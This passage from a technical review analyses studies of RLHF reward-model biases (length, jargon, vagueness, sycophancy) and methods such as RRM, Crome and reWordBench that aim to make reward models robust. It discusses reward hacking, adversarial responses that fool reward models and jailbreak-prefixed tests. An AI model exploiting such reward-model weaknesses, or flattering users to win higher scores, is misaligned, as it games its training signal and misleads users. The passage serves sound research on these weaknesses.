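The pairs don't isolate the features perfectly. In one published example, the longer answer adds advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, which is new information. In the published vagueness example, the plain version is prose and the vague one is mostly a bulleted list. A reward model that gives lists higher scores could therefore appear to reward vagueness.

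For four of the features, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited annotators in the US and UK through Prolific, a company that finds participants for online studies. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expertise. Their votes are weaker evidence because they knew what the study was testing.

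After ties and three-way splits were removed, 85 to 98 pairs remained for each feature. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on 57% of the vagueness pairs but only 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three judges flipping coins would agree 25% of the time. Judges could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimous votes rarer, but the labels for length and sycophancy are clearly noisy.

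Unlike REFORM's padding test, which a reward model could pass by liking padding, this test lets people decide which version should win.

### Skew and miscalibration

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the biased version higher. If $\Delta s_i$ is the biased version's score minus the plain version's score on pair $i$, then over $N$ pairs

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0].$$

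The ideal value is the human skew (the share of pairs in which most people chose the biased version), not zero or 50%.

Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose different versions. With $h_i = 1$ if the majority chose the biased version and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|.$$

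In statistics, miscalibration usually means that stated probabilities don't match how often things happen. In this study, it is just 100% minus pairwise accuracy.

Suppose five pairs test for length, with these made-up results:

| Pair | Human votes | Majority | Longer version's score minus shorter's | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | longer, longer, shorter | longer | +0.9 | yes |
| 2 | shorter, shorter, shorter | shorter | +0.4 | no |
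| 3 | shorter, shorter, tie | shorter | +1.1 | no |
| 4 | longer, longer, tie | longer | −0.2 | no |
| 5 | shorter, longer, shorter | shorter | −0.6 | yes |

The reward model picks the longer version in three pairs out of five, so its skew is 60%, against 40% for people. It disagrees with the majority on three pairs, so its miscalibration is also 60%. If training pushed the difference on pair 3 below zero, the model's skew would fall to 40% and match people's. But its miscalibration would still be 40%, because it would disagree with the majority on pairs 2 and 4. It would pick the longer version as often as people do, but not in the same pairs.

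### What people and reward models chose

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs that the Waterloo researchers also used. The table gives averages over the four models. The approximate figures are partly back-calculated from the published averages and confidence intervals.

| Feature | People chose the biased version | Reward models chose it | Miscalibration |
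|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | about 42% |
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | about 51% |
| Vagueness | about 15–20% | about 61% | about 51% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | about 47% | 40.6% |

The reward models greatly overvalued vagueness, and overvalued length and jargon by about 26 points each. They favored lists no more often than people did. They chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, whereas the three LLM judges in the study (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

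The reward models disagreed with people on about half of the jargon pairs. Always choosing the version without jargon would have led to disagreement on only 20.9%. Choosing the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would have led to disagreement on about 49%, so the reward models' choices seem to have had almost no connection with which particular uses of jargon people liked.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) collect much more evidence of such biases in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Reward models have favored longer answers since RLHF was first used on language models, and they also score an answer higher when it states more confidence but is otherwise identical. The measured length bias depends on whether answers to different prompts are pooled. When they tested five reward models on pooled answers to many general prompts, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.316 in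 absolute value. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.17. The correlation within a prompt matters more, because best-of-n selection and policy training compare answers to the same prompt.

Agreeing with a user's mistakes is a different problem from using a flattering tone, and reward models can handle it much worse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests where the user suggests a wrong answer to a question the reward model would otherwise get right. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama switched to the user's answer on 51.0% of such maths questions, but on only 11.7% of those in another set.

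### Does the bias come from the training data?

Bharadwaj and colleagues searched 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs for the source of the biases. When only one response in a pair used a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model could lower its training loss by learning either pattern.

They also calculated how strongly the difference in a feature between two responses correlated with which one was chosen. On the test pairs, the average correlation over the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. For length, it was −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the reward model.

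This is good evidence that reward models rely too much on these features, but weaker evidence about why. The training data do favor lists and jargon. But length was slightly negatively correlated with the choices in the training sample, about as much as in the new human votes, so a reward model that copied that pattern would not strongly prefer long answers. The preference could have come from the language model the reward model was built on, or from a pattern that a token count doesn't capture. Training new reward models on rebalanced data would be a more direct test.

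Other preference data do lean slightly toward longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which always picking the longer response matched 57.1% of the human choices on Chatbot Arena.

### Training on biased versions of rejected responses

The repair adds preference pairs in which the rejected response has more of the unwanted feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues start with Skywork pairs in which neither response has the feature. They use GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, then pair this rewrite with the original chosen response.

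Suppose someone asks how to sleep better. The chosen answer recommends a fixed bedtime, and the rejected one recommends coffee. GPT-4o rewrites the coffee answer in medical terminology, and the reward model trains on the new pair with the bedtime answer still marked as better. That label is obviously right, but such labels are less reliable when the two original answers were nearly equal and people like the added feature. No human annotators checked the new labels.

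The researchers made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the existing reward models further on them, one feature at a time. For structure and jargon, they added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. The table compares the resulting models with the originals.

| Feature | Retrained models chose the biased version | Miscalibration | Change in miscalibration, in points (95% range) |
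|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 44.9% | about 39% | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | 79.5% | 17.3% | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Jargon | 21.7% | about 34% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | about 31% | about 28% | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Sycophancy | about 39% | 44.4% | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so pairwise accuracy on these human votes rose by about seven points. Neither Adv-RM nor REFORM demonstrated such a gain in agreement with people. But these pairs were designed to contain the biases, and such pairs may be rare in ordinary use.

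Only jargon and vagueness improved by clearly more than chance. The published uncertainty ranges are somewhat too wide, because they treat the results before and after training as separate samples even though both used the same pairs. However, the largest gain was on vagueness, where the researchers cast the votes themselves. Across the other four features, miscalibration fell by an average of 3.0 points, entirely because of jargon.

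Even on jargon, the retrained models seem to have learned a general dislike of it more than better judgment about it. They chose the jargon version almost exactly as often as people did, but they disagreed with people about 34% of the time, as random choices at that rate would. Always choosing the plain version would match people's choices more often.

The test also closely resembles the training, because GPT-4o added the feature in both. The retrained models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon or vague claims, which might not help much with a policy that writes differently. Testing on human-written examples would have been a useful check.

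RewardBench scores stayed essentially the same for all five features. Training on a combined set of 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness lowered the average score by about 0.9 points. It also reduced miscalibration by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, so one reward model can learn all three corrections with little interference. These three features had already improved when trained separately, which makes the combined result look a little better than one for all five would.

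REFORM's reward model had ranked all of its new pairs the wrong way round, and further training on only those pairs ruined it. Here, the rejected response was already the worse one before GPT-4o rewrote it, so the reward model probably ranked many of the new pairs correctly from the start, and training on them would have changed its other judgments less.

### When a feature deserves some credit

People sometimes want a longer answer, and they often want a list. If a feature is partly valid, training should give it the right weight, which may not be zero. Suppose people value an extra 100 words at 0.2 points on average, while the reward model adds 0.5. A penalty of 0.3 would correct the bias. A penalty of 0.5 would make the model undervalue the extra words by 0.2 points, and a penalty of 0.8 would make it undervalue them by 0.5, which is more than the original error of 0.3.

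The results for structure look like a case of this. Before the repair, the reward models chose the structured version as often as people did, so there was no overall bias to remove. Training against lists then lowered the rate at which the models chose that version by ten points, and miscalibration rose. The rise is within the margin of error, but it is what one would expect from training a reward model against something that people chose nine times out of ten.

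The sycophancy result has a similar explanation. The reward models already chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, and retraining widened the gap. Retraining did not overcorrect for length and vagueness, where the models still chose the biased versions more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues also attribute the two increases in miscalibration to overcorrection. Checking human preferences before retraining would have shown that two of the five features didn't need a penalty.

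One could argue that sycophancy should be penalised anyway. Raters are partly responsible for it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that, in Anthropic's helpfulness data, matching the user's beliefs and biases was highly predictive of human preference. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that an assertive tone strongly biased people's judgments of whether a text was factual. A developer may reasonably want a reward model that disagrees with such votes. Agreement with people is then lower by design, so the developer needs other evidence that the answers have improved, such as fact-checking.

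The evidence of overcorrection is clearer for length. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bu and others, who balanced the training data so that length no longer predicted the choice. Accuracy on human preferences fell by 3.2 points, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 45%. The resulting policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training.

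Penalizing one feature can also make a policy show more of another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a Skywork reward model and subtracted from the reward for every token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. RLHF without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy much. This may be because a length penalty discourages caveats, while reward models tend to give confident statements higher scores.

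This experiment penalised length directly and didn't retrain the reward model, so it is only indirectly relevant to Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair. The same problem applies to both, though. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that makes the policy worse, even if the test includes the true quality of every response, because the trained policy may write responses unlike those in the test. They therefore recommend measuring several features, as well as quality, in the responses a policy writes after training with the corrected reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained no policies, so they could not make these measurements.

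### Biases that nobody has named

The pairs in this study target five features chosen in advance, whereas a search for adversarial responses can find mistakes that nobody expected. Choosing the feature in advance makes a result much easier to interpret, because one can compare people and reward models on that feature. But the method can't reveal that a reward model gives gibberish high scores or ignores punctuation, as Adv-RM's attacker did, and Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test their retrained models against such attacks.

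The known features also explain only part of what people choose. Prolific tried to predict individual choices from length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and language models' quality scores, but reached only about 66% accuracy. Disagreement between people explains some of the rest, but qualities that nobody has thought to measure may also play a part.

One way to find other possible biases is to examine the reward model's scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes generating possible explanations for a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores on 50 response pairs, then testing those explanations with altered responses. This produced six likely biases, more specific than "length" or "confidence". GPT-4o then added each bias to rejected responses to make training pairs, much as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' method. The search finds only biases that appear in the sampled pairs and that a language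 model can describe.

### A later test on human votes

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar kind of training against a larger set of human votes, 1,000 comparisons from Arena in which people had preferred the shorter, plainer answer. Five reward models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, agreed with the human choice 32.8% of the time on average. Further training on pairs that changed one feature at a time, mixed with ordinary preference data, raised this to 37.0%. An RRM-based baseline reached 37.6%.

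The improvement was uneven. One reward model went from 20.3% to 35.3%, while another fell from 50.7% to 48.2%. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Bharadwaj and colleagues had also used rose from 36.2% to 38.9%. This suggests that training on rewrites helps somewhat with answers people meet in real use, though far less than one might expect from Bharadwaj and colleagues' results for jargon and vagueness. The researchers used this training as a baseline for their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully.

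The paper's own method changes the reward model without changing its training data. In the last step, where the model turns its internal representation of a response into a score, the method reduces the weight on directions associated with features such as length or confidence. Average agreement with human votes rose to 50.8%, which is still about chance.

People chose the shorter, plainer answer in every comparison in this test, so a reward model that always did the same would score 100%. A low score also doesn't prove bias, because even a good reward model would miss some cases where a voter disliked a longer answer that most people would prefer. Adding 1,000 comparisons in which people chose the longer, more heavily formatted answer would show whether a reward model had become better at predicting which answer people prefer or had only shifted toward short answers.

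## RRM and Crome: training pairs built to separate content from style

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained against five features they had picked in advance, two of which turned out not to need this training. RRM and Crome, both developed mainly at Google DeepMind, add training pairs in which style of any kind is a poor guide to the label, so they don't need a list of features. The pairs are meant to teach the reward model to rely on content. RRM makes them by recombining responses already in the training data, while Crome has a language model write new ones.

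### Responses borrowed from other prompts

In an ordinary preference pair, both responses answer the prompt, so a reward model can often guess the label without using the prompt. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that around 60% of the chosen responses in their training data were longer than the rejected ones, so a model could get that share of the labels right by always picking the longer response.

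RRM adds pairs for which this kind of guessing fails. Suppose one user asks how to keep basil alive indoors, and the chosen answer has bullet points while the rejected one is plain prose. Another user asks how a lease differs from a mortgage, and again the chosen answer is the one with bullet points. RRM attaches all four answers to the basil question, which gives six pairs:

| Pair, as answers to the basil question | Label | Bullet points |
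|---|---|---|
| Basil (bullets) and basil (prose), the original pair | basil (bullets) wins | winner only |
| Basil (bullets) and mortgage (bullets) | basil wins | both |
| Basil (bullets) and mortgage (prose) | basil wins | winner only |
| Basil (prose) and mortgage (bullets) | basil wins | loser only |
| Basil (prose) and mortgage (prose) | basil wins | neither |
| Mortgage (bullets) and mortgage (prose) | tie | one of the two |

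In the original pair, the winning answer has the bullet points. Of the four new pairs with a winner, one has bullet points only in the winning answer and one has them only in the losing answer, so bullet points don't help predict the label. Over many prompts, the same is true of length, emoji and any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, including features nobody has noticed.

The tie works more directly. Suppose a reward model's score is roughly $a\,q(x,y) + b\,s(y)$, where $q$ measures how well response $y$ answers prompt $x$ and $s$ measures its style. Neither mortgage answer is any use for growing basil, so $q$ is about zero for both, and their scores differ by $\Delta = b\,(s(y_1) - s(y_2))$. The loss for a tie is

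$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when the bulleted answer is two points ahead. Training can lower the loss only by shrinking $b$, the weight on style.

Liu and colleagues borrow responses from two other prompts to make 14 new pairs for each original one, eight with a winner and six ties. They ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. That left 1.7 million new pairs, about a third of those they checked, alongside 700,000 original ones. Like REFORM's filter, this concentrates training on what the existing reward model gets wrong.

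Nobody checks the new labels by hand. The rule ranks even a rejected response above an answer to some other question, which is questionable for safety prompts. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house and the rejected response explains how, RRM labels that explanation as better than the basil advice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that future work filter out unsafe winning responses.

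### What RRM improved

The main RRM experiments use Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from Google. The resulting reward models read both responses together and predict which is better, instead of giving each response its own score. These are their accuracies on RewardBench:

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| Chat-Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% | +14.0 |
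| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% | +5.4 |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% | −4.0 |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% | +3.5 |

The gain on Chat-Hard is 64 more correct pairs out of 456, far too many to be luck. Ordinary chat pairs were already easy, and accuracy on them fell slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning suffered because style matters less in maths and code, but that would only explain why accuracy didn't rise, not why it fell by four points. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy rose by 6.5 points on Chat-Hard, stayed level on Safety and fell by 2.2 points on Reasoning.

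More than half of the new pairs RRM can create resemble the Chat-Hard pairs in which a polished answer misses the instruction, except that RRM's losing answer is unrelated to the prompt. So RRM may mainly have taught the reward model to check whether an answer fits the prompt, which is an improvement but not quite the same as learning to ignore style.

Liu and colleagues also ran a more direct test by planting a feature in the training data. They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses and trained an RRM and an ordinary reward model on the result. They then added the phrase to a random subset of a policy's responses and used each reward model to select the best of 8 or 64. The RRM selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. Planting an emoji in the same way gave a similar result. The phrase has no bearing on quality,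 so this is good evidence that RRM reduces reliance on at least some spurious features.

RRM also improved policies' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with GPT-4's. With best-of-64 sampling, the win rate rose from 57.6% to 63.0%, and the average response shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770. A policy trained with DPO gained less, from 41.1% to 43.3%. The paper's headline figure for the same policy is a rise from 33.5% to 52.5%, but that win rate includes an adjustment that favors shorter answers. Leaving the ties out of training made almost no difference. The adjusted win rate was 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and the score on a second test was slightly higher.

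Later studies used RRM as a baseline. It worked well in the Adv-RM experiments by Bukharin and colleagues but was less robust than REFORM in Pathmanathan and Huang's tests.

### Crome: changing one quality at a time

RRM's comparisons are coarse, since most real choices are between two answers that both fit the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents Crome, which adds comparisons between answers meant to differ in one quality, such as accuracy. A language model, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, identifies which qualities matter for each prompt and rewrites the responses.

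The first version of the paper, from 2025, gives an example in which a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The chosen response has a table that explains how each cause warms the planet. The rejected one has a less detailed table and refers to a "Table 1" that isn't there. The language model lists five qualities and weights them by importance: accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1).

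It then makes the chosen response worse in one quality at a time. To lower the accuracy, it writes that greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. This rewrite is paired with the original chosen response, which is marked as better. It also improves the rejected response. The more accurate version explains that the gases trap heat and that darker surfaces absorb more sunlight, and it is marked as better than the original rejected response. Srivastava and colleagues call these pairs causal augmentations because they teach the reward model to respond to qualities that are supposed to cause people's preferences.

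The more accurate version is also longer, so a reward model could fit that pair by preferring longer answers. To prevent this, Crome attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question, such as the one about basil, and labels them as a tie (a neutral augmentation). Since neither answer is about basil, the model learns to give no credit for accuracy or length here. The tie loss is the same as the one above, but the paper puts a minus sign in front of it in the total loss. This is presumably a mistake, since it would reward the model for breaking ties.

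A language model also checks whether each rewrite changed only the intended quality. In the example, it rejected a "more concise" version of the weaker response that was missing the table's header. A filter like RRM's then removes pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks correctly with confidence. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original, and generating the rewrites cost roughly $120.

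### Most of Crome's gains are on safety pairs

Srivastava and colleagues trained ordinary, RRM and Crome reward models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs. They built the main models on Gemma-2-9B in two versions, one that compares a pair of responses, as RRM's does, and one that scores each response separately. The RewardBench figures are averages over three training runs, and the overall scores varied little between runs.

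| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Pairwise, Crome | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |
| Scoring, ordinary | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| Scoring, RRM | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Scoring, Crome | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

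Crome beats RRM in both versions, but in the scoring version its whole lead comes from the Safety category. Averaged over the other three categories, Crome is about a point behind. Neither method helps on ordinary chat, where all the models score close to the maximum.

Results on RewardBench 2 were similar. Crome scored 63.6% overall, compared with 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for ordinary training. It did best on safety and factual accuracy but scored below ordinary training on maths and following precise instructions. RRM's largest gain, from 58.6% to 75.2%, was in the Focus category, which tests whether answers stay on topic. This fits the idea that RRM mostly teaches relevance.

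The researchers also used reWordBench, which changes RewardBench pairs in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. Accuracy averaged about 60% with ordinary training, 65% with RRM and 73% with Crome. Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, none of which it had trained on, so its robustness transferred better than in most of the earlier studies. But safety again accounts for much of the lead. Crome led by about 50 points on each of two of the four tests that put a jailbreak (text meant to get around a chatbot's safety training) before a harmful request. Without those four tests, its average lead falls from nine points to about four. Crome also scored 31 points below RRM on a test that added the losing program after the winning one, where it would never run.

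Srivastava and colleagues tested the effect of length on 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter. Crome got 83.2% of these right, RRM 67.7% and the ordinary model 63.5%. This could mean that Crome relies less on length. It could also reflect the safety gain, because a refusal is usually much shorter than the harmful answer it is paired with. Breaking the 761 pairs down by category would have settled this.

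### Better selections, but not shorter answers

In the best-of-n test, each reward model chose among responses that Gemma-2-9B had written to RewardBench prompts, and GPT-4 compared the choices. With 32 responses per prompt, Crome's choice won 45% of the time and RRM's 22%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons with either four or 32 responses. If Crome mainly protected against rare flaws that appear only in large samples, its share of wins should have grown with the number of responses.

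The judge's instructions were to focus on content and not on "writing style, formatting, length, or politeness" unless these affected how useful the answer was. People follow no such rule when they vote, so the judge was not a neutral stand-in for them.

Srivastava and colleagues ran a safety test on Crome that was not run on REFORM. They measured how often the selected response complied with a harmful request and how often it refused a harmless one. With 32 responses to choose from, the ordinary reward model selected a harmful response for 42.1% of harmful prompts and Crome for 39.4%. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed at about 6% with both, so Crome's reward model did not simply learn to favor refusals. With only two responses to choose from, however, both models selected harmful responses for between 32% and 33% of harmful prompts. Harmful selections became more common with every reward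 model as the number of responses grew, and Crome only slowed the increase.

The DPO results are less favorable to both methods:

| Reward model used for DPO | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.7% | 52.4% | 3,572 |
| RRM | 79.6% | 56.2% | 3,774 |
| Crome | 78.5% | 59.9% | 3,445 |

RRM made the policy's answers longer in this experiment but shortened them by more than a quarter in Liu and colleagues' study, so it doesn't reliably shorten answers. The two studies used different training data, and training on UltraFeedback alone may produce a different preference for length than training on the larger mixture did. Crome's policy wrote answers only 4% shorter than the ordinary policy's, and its unadjusted win rate was less than a point higher.

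### No test on human votes

Neither team tested its reward models on held-out human judgments. Srivastava and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as human preference data in the first version of their paper, but GPT-4 produced its labels. On UltraFeedback pairs kept out of training, the pairwise Crome model scored 74.0%, the ordinary pairwise model 74.6% and RRM 75.2%. Crome was slightly worse than the ordinary model at predicting the kind of preference it had trained on, but better on most of the other tests.

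That isn't necessarily bad. If GPT-4 sometimes favored an answer for its style, a reward model less influenced by style should agree with GPT-4 less often. But agreement would also drop if Crome had replaced some of GPT-4's sound judgments with Gemini's mistakes. A test on the PPE votes could have helped distinguish between these two explanations.

### Fewer spurious features, or better data?

Both methods multiply the size of the training set, so their gains might come simply from more data. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by giving RRM 25% and 50% more training examples, but its RewardBench average stayed between 82.5% and 82.8%. Crome still reached about 86% after they cut its training set by a third, so the number of examples doesn't explain its lead.

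The content of the training examples might explain the difference in results. Crome's training set contains many thousands of new responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, with labels that reflect Gemini's judgments of answer quality, while RRM's contains no new text. A fairer comparison would have used the same number of better and worse answers from Gemini, written without naming any qualities or trying to change just one.

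One experiment comes fairly close to this. The researchers had responses rewritten along five fixed features that are usually spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. The resulting reward model did clearly worse than Crome, which shows that it matters which qualities the new pairs teach. The experiment doesn't show that changing one quality at a time is better than asking a good language model for better and worse answers in general.

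Removing the ties from Crome is more informative, because the ties are the part meant to remove spurious features. These are the leads over RRM in percentage points, for the pairwise version:

| Crome's training pairs | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites only | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| Rewrites and ties on unrelated questions | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +5.4 | +8.1 |

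The ties add nearly eight points on Chat-Hard, which is good evidence that they help against polished but wrong answers. They add almost nothing on Safety or Reasoning, and they lower robustness to rewording by about a point. Srivastava and colleagues write that every kind of tie did better than rewrites alone, but on RewardBench two of the four variants, including ties between a response and its paraphrase, scored slightly lower. Most of Crome's improvement therefore comes from new examples of better and worse content.

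Results with a different dataset also favor this explanation. With 20,000 pairs from the Skywork collection in place of UltraFeedback, ordinary training alone reached 88.7% on Safety and 76.4% on reWordBench, both higher than Crome's scores with UltraFeedback. Crome still scored higher than RRM, but its lead shrank from 12.4 points to 1.2 on Safety and to 1.9 on reWordBench. Overlap between the Skywork pairs and RewardBench could account for some of this. Most likely, though, UltraFeedback has too few good safety examples, and Crome's rewrites made up for the shortage.

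Robustness can also improve without additional training. *HARVE* (2026) edits a reward model's last step, much as BiasReducer does, using a few pairs of good and reward-hacking answers to find the directions to remove. This edit made eight reward models more robust and worked better than further training on examples. Because it involves no training, the improvement can't come from better training data, whereas Crome's might.

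### Does the training have to remove the preference for style?

Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that training on RRM's pairs leaves style with no causal effect on the preference label. The argument for the tie gave style the same weight $b$ whether or not an answer fits the prompt. A neural network doesn't have to work that way. Consider a reward model with the score

$$r(x,y) = m(x,y)\,\big(10 + s(y)\big),$$

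where $m$ is 1 if the response answers the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and $s$ is a bonus between 0 and 1 for length and bullet points. Every relevant answer beats every irrelevant one by at least ten points, and any two irrelevant answers tie at zero. This model fits all of RRM's new pairs almost perfectly. Yet between two equally good relevant answers, it always picks the longer one with more bullet points.

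This matters because best-of-n selection and policy training nearly always compare relevant answers. Only the original pairs in RRM's training set do the same, and those contain the bias. RRM did make a difference among relevant answers in the planted-phrase test, which shows that real networks don't take this route completely. But the longer answers in Srivastava and colleagues' DPO experiment suggest that some preference for length can survive.

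Crome is less exposed to the problem because its rewrites compare relevant answers. But this helps only if each rewrite changes the content and leaves the style alone, as a theorem in the first version of the paper assumes. Under this and several other assumptions, the number of spurious features has little effect on how well a model can learn the true qualities. The global warming example violates the assumption about style, because the more accurate answer was also longer. The ties are supposed to correct for this, but they use unrelated questions and so have the same weakness as RRM's.

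### Whose idea of quality?

In Crome's name for its pairs, "causal" means that a language model listed the quality as important. Two of the five qualities in the example are format and conciseness, although the same paper gives formatting and length as typical spurious features. Format does matter in the example because the user asked for a table, but only the language model's judgment separates the format that people want from the format that merely raises a reward model's score.

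The rewrites can also introduce errors that the automatic check misses. To make the chosen response less concise, the language model added that when trees are gone, "sunlight is reflected back, causing warming", which contradicts the previous sentence's claim that cleared land reflects less sunlight. The rewrite is therefore less accurate as well as less concise. The label is still right because the original is better in both respects, but a subtler error in an "improved" answer could reverse the label. Neither version of the paper reports having people check a sample.

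Srivastava and colleagues argue that Crome does more than copy Gemini's judgments, because the trained reward model beats Gemini itself on RewardBench, 87.9% to 85.0%. But the reward model with ordinary training already beat Gemini on Chat by about four points. A model that kept this strength and learned from Gemini where Gemini was better could beat it overall without any causal reasoning. The reward model seems to have learned from Gemini in this way on Safety, where Crome raised its score from about 77% to 87%, close to Gemini's 86.3%.

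The choice of language model also affects the results. Replacing Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, lowered the reWordBench average from 73% to 68% and brought accuracy on Chat-Hard below RRM's. If Gemini or Gemma rates certain kinds of answer higher than people would, Crome will train the reward model to do the same, and a test that uses another language model as the judge may well give the reward model a higher score for it.

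## Making reward models robust without adding adversarial responses to their data

Crome's gains seem to come mostly from Gemini's new examples of good and bad answers, so they are weak evidence about the effects of robustness. A cleaner test would be to make a reward model more robust without training it on new answers labeled better or worse. Two methods from 2025 do this by adding a term to the training loss. Adversarial Reward Auditing, from 2026, does not change the reward model, but trains a separate detector that lowers suspicious scores while the policy is learning.

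### Changes that should leave the ranking alone

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested how fragile leading reward models were by altering the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways. Some alterations, such as paraphrases, typos and extra spaces around punctuation marks, keep the meaning. Others make the text worse but don't change which response is better. For example, one adds ten quotation marks to each side of both responses, and a reward model should still score the better one higher.

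The coding and maths alterations are more adversarial. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the right solution always puts its final answer in a box, while the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on response pairs altered in 28 ways. All ten lost substantial accuracy, and some alterations pushed it below 50%, worse than guessing. Of the seven models that score each response separately, the most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the alterations.

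### Scoring paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues then trained a more robust reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates each response separately instead of comparing two. Llama-3-70B paraphrased every response, and the loss for a response $y$ with rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde y$ became

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

with $\alpha=10$. The second term penalises the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. It adds no judgment of quality beyond the assumption that a paraphrase is about as good as the original.

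They also trained a model that simply treats each paraphrase as another example with the same rating. This pulls the two scores together as well, but more gently. If the original scores $a$ and the paraphrase $b$, the loss is

$$(a-s)^2+(b-s)^2=2\Big(\frac{a+b}{2}-s\Big)^2+\frac{1}{2}(a-b)^2,$$

so the gap between them has a weight of one half instead of 10. Both models trained on the same text, which makes this a fair test of the penalty. On Chat pairs, the alterations cost the ordinary model 15.3 points of accuracy, the model with extra examples 12.2 and the model with the penalty 7.9. The order was the same in the other three categories, so the penalty made the model more robust than the added text could.

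The table compares the ordinary model with the one trained with the penalty.

| Category | Original pairs, ordinary | Original pairs, penalty | Altered pairs, ordinary | Altered pairs, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category, adding about 96 errors across 2,985 pairs. That is too many to explain by the choice of pairs. The penalty raised accuracy on altered pairs by three or four points in every category except Safety, where accuracy fell.

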